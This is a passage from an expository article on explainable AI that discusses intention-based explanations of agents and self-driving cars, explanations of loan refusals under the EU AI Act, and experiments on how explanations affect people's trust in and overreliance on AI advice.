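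The program reports an intention only when its probability is above a threshold set by the user. With a threshold of 0.5, it reports that the robot in the hall intends to charge, but with a threshold of 0.8 it does not. *Interpretability* is the share of the time that the agent has an intention above the threshold, and *reliability* is the average probability that it will fulfil such an intention. Raising the threshold makes the explanations more reliable but leaves more behaviour unexplained.

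The researchers tried this on pairs of agents that cook soup in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. In one situation, an agent was holding a dish in front of a pot of finished soup. Most onlookers would say that it was about to serve the soup, but its intention to do so was only 0.505. Its partner was near the dishes and often picked one up too, and the first agent then tended to let the partner serve. The agent can say that it intends to serve if the threshold is 0.5, but not if it is 0.51. As a check, they also tested an agent that acted at random, and it scored extremely poorly.

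### Policy graphs on real roads

Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, applied the method to 830 recorded drives, each about 20 seconds long. They described each situation with 11 features, such as the car's speed and whether a pedestrian was ahead, and proposed both safe and unsafe goals. These are some of the results with a threshold of 0.5:

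| Goal | Interpretability | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Any goal on the list | 75.7% | 92.0% |
| Let a pedestrian cross at a crossing | 1.0% | 83.6% |
| Ignore a stop sign | 3.2% | 90.2% |

The overall figures are high largely because staying in lane was by far the most common goal, and the car rarely failed at it. The car could achieve this goal by going straight, speeding up or braking while correctly positioned. Reliability also can't fall below the threshold, because it averages only probabilities above it. Those probabilities come from the graph itself, so a stricter test would build the graph from some drives and count how often the car fulfilled its supposed intentions in others.

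Even a perfect score would only show that a goal predicts behaviour. For example, the method attributes an intention to ignore a stop sign when the car is likely to pass it without braking or stopping, but a car that failed to detect the sign would do the same. An engineer would need to know which had happened, but couldn't find out from the graph, because it contains what the observers recorded about the scene, not how the car's software represented it.

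The method also depends on someone thinking of the right goal. In one drive, the car braked when another vehicle cut in without signalling. The program's explanation was that braking furthered a change to the left lane, although braking had only a 20 per cent chance of increasing that intention, and only by 0.008. The list of goals did not include the obvious one, avoiding a collision, which Montese and colleagues suggest adding. The program should probably also give no reason when the increase is this small.

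Anyone watching the drive would have guessed the right purpose at once, but would have had nothing to check the guess against. A policy graph can rule out a guess that doesn't fit the agent's behaviour, but it can't show that the guessed goal helped produce that behaviour. Neither paper tested the explanations on users, though Montese and colleagues plan to.

### Does mental language mislead people?

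Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues warn that attributing intentions to opaque agents can be dangerous, since some agents may not have any. One risk is that people credit a machine with abilities it lacks. Thellman and de Graaf describe an experiment in which 155 people watched a video of someone distracting a robot and moving a ball from under one cup to another. Nineteen per cent explained the robot's behaviour by saying it believed the person was deceiving it, although robots like this one arguably can't think about people's beliefs. Those participants were less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a negotiation.

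Another risk, which Gyevnar and colleagues point out, is that a company could deflect blame from its designers after a crash by describing the car's actions as if a person had taken them. Saying "the car decided to overtake", for example, makes it easy to forget that people chose how the car weighs speed against safety.

Defenders of mental language give Dennett's reply, that it can be useful even if machines have no minds. Thellman and Ziemke (2019), in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, separate four questions that researchers often confuse:

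- Do robots have minds?
- Do people think that they do?
- Which mental states do people attribute to them?
- Does attributing mental states help people predict them?

People who watch Donald Duck chase two chipmunks say he is angry about his stolen popcorn, even though they know he has no feelings. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) similarly argues that an explanation can give people a coherent picture of an AI system whether or not that picture is philosophically correct.

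The reply is convincing about minds in general, but it doesn't settle the fourth question. Mental terms help people predict what a chess computer will do, but add nothing to predictions about a thermostat. Thellman and Ziemke wrote in 2019 that researchers had largely not assessed how useful these terms are for robots. They proposed testing this with cases in which a robot's belief is false. For example, a researcher could show people a car whose view of a crossing is blocked and ask what it will do. If people predict more accurately after reading "the car thinks the crossing is empty" than after reading "the camera can't see the crossing", the mental wording is useful. But it could easily make predictions worse, because a human driver who can't see a crossing knows that someone may be there, and the car's software may not allow for this.

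Avoiding mental words wouldn't remove the first risk, since some people inferred from the robot's behaviour that it suspected a trick. Explanations may be needed to correct such ideas. In *Explainable artificial agents*, Papagni (2022) considers it ethical to attribute intentions to artificial agents as long as it remains obvious that they are artificial. He wants explanations to help users find the most suitable way to interpret each situation.

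Designers can also state a purpose without a mental verb such as "wanted" or "feared", as in "The car slowed down to avoid hitting anyone on the crossing." Gyevnar and colleagues did not compare such sentences with "the car wanted to avoid hitting anyone", so the preference they found for purposes doesn't show that people need the mental wording. Where the car's sensors differ from a person's senses, the explanation can add a mechanism to the purpose: "The building blocked the camera's view, so the car slowed down in case someone was crossing." This explanation is faithful only if the software slows the car when its view is blocked, which the manufacturer can check by removing the building from a simulation.

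## Loan refusals: what would have changed the decision

Someone watching a self-driving car stop mostly wants to understand why, and onlookers rated purpose-based explanations of such cars above counterfactual ones. Someone refused a loan also needs grounds to contest the decision or a way to get a different one next time. They can easily guess that the bank wants its money back, and knowing this doesn't help them. Unlike the car, a scoring program classifies applications rather than carrying out actions over time, so an explanation has to cite facts about the applicant and the rules the program applies to them.

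### One refusal, four explanations

In this invented example, Nora asks her bank for a €20,000 loan. The bank's program scores each application and refuses any with fewer than 30 points.

| Fact about Nora | Rule | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Income of €38,000 a year | 1 point per €1,000, up to 40 | +38 |
| Five years in the same job | 4 points per year, up to 20 | +20 |
| One missed payment, in March | 15 points off for each | −15 |
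| Loan of €20,000 | 1 point off per €1,000 | −20 |
| Total | | 23 |

The bank could explain the refusal in four ways, all of them true:

- weights of factors: "Your income (+38) and time in your job (+20) counted for you. The size of the loan (−20) and a missed payment (−15) counted against you."
- a counterfactual: "If you had asked for €13,000, we would have approved the loan."
- a contrast with another applicant: "We approved someone with the same income, job history and loan size who had not missed a payment."
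- a semi-factual, which describes a change that would have made no difference: "Even if your income had been €60,000, we would have refused the loan."

An explanation that helps someone change a decision can be a poor basis for contesting it. Nora can use the counterfactual to apply again, this time for €13,000. But suppose she never missed a payment, and the bank has confused her record with someone else's. With the right record, she would have 38 points and get the full loan. The weights and the contrast would both alert her to the mistake, but the counterfactual would lead her to borrow €7,000 less than she could have.

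Facts that nobody can change raise the same problem. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn and Alikhani, 2025) describes Jane, a retired 67-year-old woman who wonders whether a bank refused her a loan because of her age. "If you had been 40, we would have approved the loan" is useless as advice but would be strong evidence for a discrimination complaint. Designers who include only changes that applicants can make will leave this explanation out.

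Aryal and Keane (2026) point out in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* that counterfactuals also assume that everything else stays the same. An applicant told that a higher income would have been enough might move to a better-paid job and lose the points earned for time in the old one. A bank that offers a counterfactual as advice should mention such side effects and say how long the advice will hold.

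### Liking counterfactuals and learning from them

Psychologists at Trinity College Dublin ran four experiments to test whether counterfactuals help people more than causal explanations with the same content. In the first, 177 people studied 16 decisions by an app, which judged whether a person was over the legal alcohol limit for driving or, for the other participants, whether a chemical was safe to handle. The chemical cases were the alcohol cases with technical labels, so participants couldn't rely on what they already knew.

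Each decision came with an explanation. Participants in the counterfactual groups might read that Elliot would have been over the limit if he had drunk on an empty stomach, while those in the causal groups might read that he was under the limit because he had drunk on a full stomach. After rating how helpful each explanation was, everyone predicted the app's decisions in 16 new cases without explanations.

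People rated the counterfactuals as more helpful (p < 0.001), and questionnaires about satisfaction and trust gave broadly similar results. But the counterfactuals did not help them predict the app's output more accurately (p = 0.71). Participants got 66 per cent of the alcohol cases and 56 per cent of the chemical cases right, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. An earlier study of the alcohol app also found that counterfactuals raised satisfaction and trust more than causal explanations did, without making predictions more accurate. A bank that chose its explanations by customer satisfaction could therefore make customers happier without improving their understanding of its decisions.

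In the second experiment, 173 people imagined that the new cases described themselves and decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical. This time, the counterfactual groups agreed with the app slightly more often, and the researchers conclude that counterfactuals may help people with their own decisions.

The detailed results suggest a less welcome explanation, that people who had seen counterfactuals were more willing to go ahead whether or not it was safe. They were right about 15 percentage points more often than people who had seen causal explanations when it was safe to go ahead, but about 8 points less often when it was unsafe. Their overall accuracy rose by only three or four points, and they also decided more often to drive when they were over the limit.

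The researchers interpret their results to mean that people learn most from an explanation that mentions a bad outcome. A counterfactual mentions one when things have gone well, and a causal explanation mentions one when they have gone badly. A refused loan is a bad outcome, so on this view too, a causal explanation might teach Nora more than a counterfactual.

In the last two experiments, with 370 people in total, the app got every case wrong and gave false explanations for its answers. Counterfactuals no longer had a significant advantage on any measure. People rated the false explanations much less helpful for alcohol than for chemicals, presumably because they knew that an empty stomach doesn't keep anyone under the limit. A loan applicant like Nora can spot a false claim about her payments, but she can't easily tell whether the bank's rule about time in a job makes sense.

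### What people choose after a refusal

Counterfactuals are more popular when a decision has gone against someone. Ahn and Alikhani gave each of 698 people in the USA one of six scenarios, which included a loan refusal, a delayed journey, medical results and film recommendations. Participants ranked six explanations of the system's output:

- a complete list of causes
- a counterfactual
- a contrast with someone who got the opposite result
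- a contrast with the user's own earlier situation
- a short comparison with people who got the same result
- a thorough comparison with people who got the same result.

Across all the scenarios, people rated the complete list highest for every quality they judged, including how understandable, useful and trustworthy it was. Contrastive explanations were not generally the favourites, but for the loan refusal, the counterfactual and the contrast with a successful applicant were the most popular.

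However, among the participants who commented on comparisons, 14 disliked being compared with other applicants, while 17 liked being compared with typical or similar people. The study measured only people's opinions of the explanations, not their understanding.

*Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues, 2021) compared the explanations people preferred for loan approvals and refusals. Each of 960 people read about applications for either a laptop loan or a mortgage, which the bank had either approved or refused. They repeatedly chose between a counterfactual and a ranking of factors by importance. One version of the ranking showed factors both for and against approval, like the weights in Nora's case. The next table gives the chance, calculated from the published estimates, that a typical participant would choose this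 version over an otherwise similar counterfactual.

| Loan | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 86% | 57% |
| Mortgage | 83% | 49% |

In Ramon and colleagues' study, a refusal made counterfactuals about as popular as the ranking, with no significant difference between them, whereas Ahn and Alikhani's participants put counterfactuals near the top. The results may differ because Ahn and Alikhani's participants ranked six explanations instead of choosing between two. Ramon and colleagues also asked what a fictional customer would prefer. Neither study asked people about a refusal of their own, and people who have been refused a loan might care more about getting the money or proving the bank wrong.

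In *From Facts to Foils*, Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025) showed 17 people six scenes from an automated home and office, such as a meeting-room door that stayed locked. For each scene, participants ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual and no explanation. Overall, they preferred neither kind of explanation to the other. They leaned towards counterfactuals when they wanted to change the situation and could act on the explanation, and towards causal explanations when they were short of time. They also found the causal explanations more clearly worded, rating them 4.24 on average, compared with 2.94 for the counterfactuals. The sample was small and came from the researchers' personal contacts, but the pattern fits the results for loans.

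The program that generated these counterfactuals first looks for changes that would have produced the outcome the user expected. If the user can make some of these changes, it discards those that nobody can make, such as a change in the weather. It then scores the rest, favouring fewer changes, more recent events and smaller side effects.

In one of the paper's examples, Alice walks into her living room, which she wants to keep dark, and finds the lamp on. The program's explanation is that the lamp would have been off if the room had been empty, but Alice can only make that happen by leaving. So besides filtering out impossible changes, the program must account for what the user wants to keep. Likewise, advice to borrow €13,000 wouldn't help Nora if she needs €20,000 to mend her roof.

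### "Even if" explanations

A semi-factual can save an applicant from wasted effort. Nora might otherwise spend a year trying for a pay rise, which could add at most two points to her score. But "even if your income had been €60,000" doesn't explain why she was refused. Aryal and Keane tested whether people want the reason included, as in "Even if your income had been €60,000, we would have refused the loan, because you recently missed a payment."

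Fifteen participants saw 32 loan decisions, half of them refusals. For each decision, they chose the more useful of two semi-factuals, one with the extra reason and one without. They chose the version with the reason in 80 per cent of choices about refusals and 69 per cent of choices about approvals. Fifteen people are too few to represent loan applicants. Because both options were semi-factuals, the result also doesn't show that anyone would prefer a semi-factual to a counterfactual or a list of factors.

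Aryal and Keane's program finds the extra reason in three steps. In their example, a bank has approved a $20,000 loan for an applicant with a credit score of 550.

1. The program changes one fact as far as it plausibly can without changing the decision. Here, it raises the loan to $65,000.
2. It moves from the real application to the altered one in small steps, and calculates at each step how much every fact contributes to the decision.
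3. It looks for a fact whose contribution grows while that of the altered fact shrinks. Here, this is the credit score, so the bank can say, "Even if you had asked for $65,000, we would have approved the loan, because your credit score is good enough."

This works only if the facts interact in the scoring model. In Nora's case they don't, since the missed payment lowers her score by the same 15 points whatever she earns. For a simple model like this one, the bank could remove each fact in turn and see whether the decision changes. Without the missed payment, Nora would get the loan on her present income, so the missed payment is a reason for the refusal.

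Semi-factuals can also discourage people from acting. Aryal and Keane cite psychological research in which "even if" thinking had this effect, and also weakened people's belief that one thing had caused another and reduced their regret. That may be kind to someone who could have done nothing differently. But Nora may conclude that her case is hopeless when a smaller loan or a corrected record would get her the money, which suits a bank that would rather not handle appeals.

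### Giving a range instead of a single figure

Most programs that produce counterfactuals give a single altered case, such as a loan of exactly €13,000. An interval counterfactual gives a range, such as "We would have approved any loan between €5,000 and €13,000." With the range, Nora doesn't have to guess whether €12,000 would also be acceptable.

*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) tested counterfactuals with ranges on 236 people, using house prices instead of loans. Participants saw facts about a house and an AI's estimate of its price. One group got no explanation. The others got either an importance score for each fact, a counterfactual with single values, or a counterfactual with ranges. Both kinds of counterfactual described changes to the house that would have lowered the AI's estimate by €50,000.

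The experiment had three parts:

- *Estimating prices with the AI's help.* Only the group with ranges came significantly closer to the true prices than the group without explanations.
- *Predicting the AI's estimates without seeing them.* The groups did not differ significantly.
- *Choosing whether to rely on the AI or on themselves.* The group with ranges chose the AI more often than the group without explanations, but only when they could see all the facts about the house.

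Röber and colleagues found no significant differences between the three kinds of explanation, although they describe ranges as clearly superior. Ranges did significantly better than no explanation, while single values narrowly missed significance (p = 0.079), which is weak evidence that ranges are better than single values. People's greater reliance on the AI was reasonable here because its estimates tended to be more accurate than their own. The researchers did not vary the AI's accuracy, so the experiment can't show whether people given ranges would also notice when to overrule it.

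### What Article 86 requires

In the European Union, an applicant may have a legal right to an explanation. Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems. Leaseurope, a European leasing industry association, notes that systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. If a decision has legal effects on a person or affects them to a similar degree, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in reaching the decision and of the decision's main elements.

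It is not entirely clear when Nora could start relying on this right. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. However, on 24 July 2026 the EU published an amending regulation that postponed some of the rules on high-risk systems. For uses such as credit scoring, these rules will now apply from 2 December 2027.

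Article 86 seems to have applied since August 2026, because it is in Chapter IX of the Act and the postponed rules are in the first three sections of Chapter III. But the postponed rules include those for classifying a system as high-risk, and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, so a bank could argue that nobody can use the right to an explanation until the classification rules apply. Until a court or regulator settles the question, applicants can count on the right only from December 2027.

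Article 86 doesn't prescribe a form of explanation, and none of Nora's four would clearly satisfy it alone. All of them leave out the role of the AI system, such as whether the program refused the loan by itself or an employee reviewed its score. They also differ in how well they cover the main elements of the decision:

- The weights come closest, provided that the bank uses words an ordinary customer understands.
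- The counterfactual mentions the size of the loan but not the missed payment.
- The contrast gives the missed payment as the reason but treats the size of the loan only as something the two applicants had in common.
- The semi-factual mentions only income, which was not the obstacle. Adding the missed payment would help, but would still leave out the size of the loan.

The bank could combine the weights with a counterfactual and an account of the procedure: "Our scoring program gave your application 23 points, and it refuses anything below 30. No employee reviewed the decision. The size of the loan and a missed payment in March counted against you. If you did not miss that payment, please send us proof and we will score your application again. Even with the missed payment, we would have approved a loan of €13,000."

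This gives Nora a way to contest the refusal and a way to get a loan despite it. The sentence about the employee matters as much as the points, because she learns from it that nobody has yet considered her circumstances. If an employee looked at the application but always confirms the program's score, the bank should tell her so, since "an employee reviewed your application" would suggest a second opinion that she never got.

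## A food-choice assistant: explanations people like and explanations that help

Nora heard the reasons after the bank's program had already refused her loan. When an AI system instead advises a person who makes the decision, researchers can check whether explanations improve that decision. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) did this in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, using a simulated assistant that judged the fat content of meals. People who used its advice preferred the kind of explanation that made them more likely to repeat its mistakes.

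### Predicting the AI or deciding with its help

The researchers showed people photographs of 24 plates of food and asked, for example, whether fat made up at least 30 per cent of the nutrients on the plate. The AI answered the same question, got a quarter of the plates wrong, and explained itself in one of two ways:

- *Examples:* four photographs of plates that the AI considered similar and whose fat content it knew.
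- *Ingredient lists:* the main ingredients that the AI had recognised on the plate. The researchers count this as a rule-based explanation, because people use general knowledge about ingredients to reach a conclusion about the plate.

Each participant who received explanations saw examples for half the plates and ingredient lists for the other half. Either kind of explanation could expose a mistake by the AI. In one case, the examples showed that the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. In another, the ingredient list included avocado and bacon for a plate of apples and beetroot.

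In the prediction task, 183 people saw the explanation and the true fat content, and predicted what the AI would answer. Researchers call this a proxy task because it stands in for real use. In the decision task, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's answers with explanations, 19 saw only the answers, and 18 had no AI.

| Task and measure | Examples | Ingredient lists |
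|---|---|---|
| Prediction: trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Prediction: share who preferred this kind | 62% | 38% |
| Prediction: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Decision: trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Decision: share who preferred this kind | 37% | 63% |
| Decision: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who had to predict the AI's answers preferred and trusted examples, but predicted equally well with examples and ingredient lists. People who had to make the decisions preferred and trusted ingredient lists, but were much better at overruling the AI's wrong answers when they saw examples (p = 0.01). The two kinds of explanation did not differ significantly when the AI was right, or in overall accuracy.

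A designer who asked users of the real assistant what they liked would therefore have chosen ingredient lists, which were worse at exposing mistakes. The prediction task would have led the designer to choose examples, but only because its participants liked them. Predicting an AI's output is a more demanding test than rating an explanation, but here it did not reveal a 15-point difference in how often people caught the AI's mistakes.

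Explanations of either kind helped on average. People got 46 per cent of the plates right without AI, 68 per cent with its answers alone and 74 per cent with explanations. But the AI was right 75 per cent of the time, so people with explanations did about as well as if they had copied its every answer.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the preferences reversed because people avoid mental effort. People predicting the AI's answer have to study the explanation, so they preferred examples, which they found less demanding. People judging a meal can skip the explanation and accept the AI's answer, and a list of ingredients may make the AI look competent even to those who haven't checked it. In a follow-up, eight of the 11 people who did the decision task while thinking aloud preferred examples. The researchers suggest that talking made them study the explanations more closely. This account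 is plausible, but the experiments did not measure how carefully people read the explanations.

### How trust can rise without better decisions

Each question about a plate had only two possible answers, so anyone who answered incorrectly when the AI was wrong had given the AI's answer. People did this 52 per cent of the time with ingredient lists and 37 per cent of the time with examples. Following a system when it is wrong is called overreliance, and it can look like success in a study that records only how often people agree with the AI.

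In this invented example, a person judges 100 meals with an AI that is right about 80 of them:

| Number of meals | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the AI when it is right (out of 80) | 64 | 68 |
| Agrees with the AI when it is wrong (out of 20) | 8 | 12 |
| Agrees with the AI in total | 72 | 80 |
| Decides correctly | 76 | 76 |

The explanations lead to four more correct decisions when the AI is right and four more mistakes when it is wrong. The person agrees with the AI more often and may well report more trust in it, but makes no more correct decisions overall. If following wrong advice does more harm than rejecting right advice, as it could for someone with a food allergy, the explanations leave the person worse off.

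One experiment suggests that an explanation can make people less likely to follow an AI's wrong advice in one way and more likely in another. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) tested 200 people who classified prices with an AI's help, with or without explanations. The researchers counted how often people abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, which was directly linked to fewer of these mistakes. But transparency was also linked to more trust in the AI's competence and a stronger sense that the AI was responsible for the decision, and both were linked to more mistakes. The researchers did not find comparable effects on how often people corrected their own errors by following good advice. They varied the explanations but only measured trust and perceived responsibility, so the links between these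 two and the mistakes are correlations.

A misleading explanation can raise trust even more. Buçinca and colleagues cite work by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more when they saw misleading explanations than when they saw truthful ones that revealed the bias.

### True explanations and complete ones

A designer can simplify an explanation by leaving things out or by describing a simpler process than the real one. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) tested these options separately. They call an explanation sound if each part of it is true of the system, and complete if it covers the whole system.

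Their music recommender found artists through listeners with similar tastes, then used 100 decision trees to choose songs. A decision tree sorts songs through a series of questions about features such as tempo and loudness. Seventeen people with no background in computer science each listened to up to eight recommendations and received explanations on paper. After each song, a researcher asked them why they thought the system had chosen it. The researchers scored each participant's understanding from 0 to 10, based on the number of correct and incorrect statements in their answers.

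| Version | How it explained the choice of song | How much it covered | Participants' understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | A sample of the real trees | 15 similar listeners, the AI's confidence and a chart of the whole process | Three of the four best scores |
| Medium on both | One tree that imitated the real ones | 10 similar listeners and the AI's confidence | Mostly among the lowest scores |
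| Sound but incomplete | A sample of the real trees | 5 similar listeners | Among the worst |
| Complete but unsound | A single feature, such as loudness | The same as the sound and complete version | Second-best average |

Completeness seemed to help most, although Kulesza and colleagues had expected the medium version to strike the best balance. People who got either complete version named more features that the recommender used (5.5 on average, compared with 4.3) and fewer that it didn't (4.6, compared with 6.3). They also thought the explanations were more worth the effort. The chart of the process was especially useful, but hardly anyone mentioned the AI's confidence.

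Explanations that were sound but incomplete worked badly. People who saw the real trees spent much of their attention on them and expressed about twice as many doubts and questions as the others. However, the complete but unsound version received the three lowest trust scores. One participant couldn't understand why the explanations kept citing only loudness. The distrust was justified, since the recommender used several features, but participants misidentified the problem and thought that this version left out important information.

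With only four or five people per version, these patterns are suggestive at best. The researcher also asked a question after every song, which made people study the explanations, much as the prediction task made people study the meal explanations. Someone listening to music at home might ignore a chart of the whole process.

When users find full explanations too much trouble, Kulesza and colleagues advise designers to give up some soundness and keep completeness. This might be acceptable for recommending songs, but it is a poor choice for an assistant whose mistakes matter. Users can't find out where the real process went wrong by reading about one that never took place. Leaving out true details is usually safer, as long as the explanation keeps the ones that could reveal a mistake.

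### Explanations with no content

Some explanations are neither sound nor unsound because they add no information, like the household robot's restatements of its actions. In *The Drawback of Insight*, Pias, Akter and colleagues (2024) tested whether such empty explanations affect how much people agree with an AI.

About 225 people in the USA saw 60 blurred photographs with labels from a simulated AI, which got one in five wrong. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions. For a photograph of a trophy, these were:

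- no explanation: "This is a trophy."
- an empty explanation: "This is a trophy because it looks like a trophy."
- a meaningful explanation, which mentioned a gold-coloured cup and a white square base.

People who were less comfortable with technology agreed more with labels that had no explanation than with labels that had either kind. So did people who scored high on neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxiety and other unpleasant emotions. Each extra point of neuroticism lowered agreement, relative to labels with no explanation, by 0.13 points on a 7-point scale for meaningful explanations and by 0.15 for empty ones. These effects are small, and because they are nearly equal, these people may have reacted more to the extra text than to its content.

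Pias and colleagues conclude that designers should not give explanations to people who are high in neuroticism and uncomfortable with technology. But agreeing with a label doesn't show that someone would prefer to have no explanation, and the published results don't separate right labels from wrong ones. The explanations may have helped people reject more of the wrong labels, in which case withholding them would raise agreement by making mistakes harder to notice.

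### When someone prefers what the majority doesn't

The explanation that a large majority prefers can still be wrong for a particular person. In *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study Measuring Diverse Explainability* (Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay, 2023), 17 people directed a simulated self-driving car through a city with hidden roadblocks. At each junction, an assistant recommended a direction and explained it with a sentence, a decision tree or a picture that highlighted relevant parts of the scene. About 30 per cent of its advice was wrong.

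Participants ranked sentences highest, highlighted pictures second and decision trees last, and the differences were significant, though 20 per cent preferred trees to pictures. Sentences also led participants to accept wrong advice less often than pictures did, but more than a quarter did at least as well with another format. Several did worst with the format they liked best. *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (2023) likewise reports that people preferred formats that led to poorer performance.

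Sentences may have done better partly because of how the researchers marked bad advice. They told participants that an explanation was wrong if it mentioned an irrelevant factor, such as the time of day. Such a factor is easy to spot in a sentence like "We should turn left because it's near noon", and probably harder to spot in a picture or a tree. Real mistakes are rarely marked so clearly, so another format might work better outside the experiment.

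### Learning from choices and mistakes

If people differ this much, a system could learn which explanations suit each user. It would need two kinds of information: which explanations the person likes, and how well they decide after seeing them. A simple version could score each kind of explanation like this:

```
score = w × (chance that the user likes it)
      + (1 − w) × (chance that the user then decides correctly)
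```

The weight *w*, between 0 and 1, sets how much preference counts. Suppose a user likes 80 per cent of the ingredient lists and 50 per cent of the examples, but decides correctly 60 per cent of the time with lists and 75 per cent with examples. With *w* at 0.5, lists score 0.70 and examples 0.63, so the assistant gives lists. With *w* at 0.2, lists score 0.64 and examples 0.70, so it gives examples. The assistant could lower *w* whenever the user starts making mistakes.

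*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025) describes a more sophisticated system for the driving task. After every junction, the system asked whether the person wanted more explanations in the same format. Its neural network stored a set of numbers for each person, so it could adapt to individuals while still learning from everyone's data. The system balanced each person's preferences against their performance as the task went on.

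People made significantly fewer mistakes with this system than with one that considered only their preferences or one that chose formats at random. They also felt it accommodated their preferences better than a system that didn't adapt to them, even though it also took performance into account.

Outside an experiment, a system like this needs a way to know which decisions were correct. A driver who takes a wrong turn soon finds out on reaching a roadblock, but a diner may never learn how much fat was in a meal. The food assistant could occasionally include a test meal whose fat content it knows. It should not count agreement with its advice as success, because it would then learn to give the most persuasive explanations.

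Overreliance is also slow to measure because it shows only when the AI is wrong. If the food assistant is wrong about one meal in four, 40 meals give only ten chances to see whether the user catches a mistake, or five for each kind of explanation. Starting with data from other people helps. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows how a system can learn from records of past decisions which kind of help to give, to whom and when. The system can aim for accurate decisions or for teaching people the task, and these aims may call for different help.

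### Is a personality test a shortcut?

A designer might choose explanations for each user with a questionnaire instead of by observing them. Researchers have been especially interested in need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. One might expect people who enjoy it to study explanations more carefully and catch more mistakes.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, found no sign of this among 288 people who each judged eight loan applications. Participants with a high need for cognition were no more accurate than the others (p = 0.78) and found the task no easier. Need for cognition also did not predict how people rated explanations in the household survey.

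The loan study adds evidence that people can benefit from explanations they find harder to understand. Participants found counterfactuals less understandable than explanations that gave the weight of each factor. Yet counterfactuals came closest to improving overall accuracy, narrowly missing the researchers' strict significance threshold (p = 0.015, when they required 0.01). A follow-up analysis suggests that counterfactuals multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 2.4 when the AI was wrong and made almost no difference when it was right, assuming the researchers coded their model in the usual way.

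A reanalysis by the same researchers gives some support to tailoring explanations by personality. In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) combined data from 242 people across loan decisions and job-applicant screening. They compared explanations of the individual decision with summaries of how the model works in general. The table shows how often people followed the AI when it was wrong and had low confidence in its answer.

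| Need for cognition | Summary of the model | Explanation of the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 28% | 11% |
| High | 17% | 24% |

Explanations of the decision seem to have protected people who don't enjoy effortful thinking and misled those who do. But the result comes from 133 decisions and is barely significant (p = 0.041). The percentages are also hard to reconcile with the published regression, which implies that people with a low need for cognition followed the AI about 81 per cent of the time when they judged job applicants with a summary of the model. Designers should wait for a replication before sorting people by personality. They can get more direct evidence by watching which mistakes a user catches.

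### The average effect on decisions

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether explanations improve decisions. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies in which people chose between two answers. AI advice with explanations improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations over having no AI, but by only 0.09 over AI advice alone (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). A gain of 0.09 would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

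Even this may be too high, because the effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias but only 0.05, and not significant, in those with a low risk. The type of explanation made no significant difference. The estimates were 0.11 for explanations that show the importance of each factor, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals.

Explanations seem to affect trust more strongly. Atf and Lewis found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust, which corresponds to roughly 0.4 standard deviations. The comparison is rough because the two reviews cover different studies and outcomes, but it is consistent with explanations often making people more trusting without making them much better at judging advice.

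Explanations can help in some cases even if their average effect is small. In an experiment with 4,302 people, Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension of radiology*, found that explanations improved laypeople's ability to classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal. Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. Haag analysed the overall share of correct decisions, so an explanation that helps people follow good advice but also makes them follow bad advice could appear to have no effect.

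### When preference should count

Preference still matters, because an explanation can't help someone who won't read it. One participant in the music study, who got the sound but incomplete version, said she probably should have looked more closely at the page about the song. She thought it could have been useful but was still struggling to understand it. Designers would miss this problem if they measured only how much people learn when a researcher makes them pay attention.

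People may also want an explanation for a purpose that the researchers didn't test. For example, someone who asks the food assistant about a meal may want to learn to cook with less fat. An ingredient list could be more useful for that than photographs of similar plates, even if it is worse at helping people notice the AI's mistakes. When people prefer an explanation that seems to perform worse, researchers should ask why before they overrule the preference.

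Sometimes people have no decision to make after hearing an explanation. If the cleaning robot has already wiped up the juice and its owner is merely curious, the explanation only needs to be true and satisfy the owner. Even then, an owner who liked today's explanation may be less inclined to check the floor tomorrow.

Satisfaction is weaker evidence when people can't check what they are rating. In *Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026), ten novices and ten experts in machine learning evaluated explanations in a program for building AI models. The novices rated the explanations as useful, accurate and trustworthy, while the experts were more critical of how complete and detailed they were. The sample was small and the overall difference was not quite significant (p = 0.08). Still, novices are less able to notice when an explanation is inaccurate or leaves something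 out.

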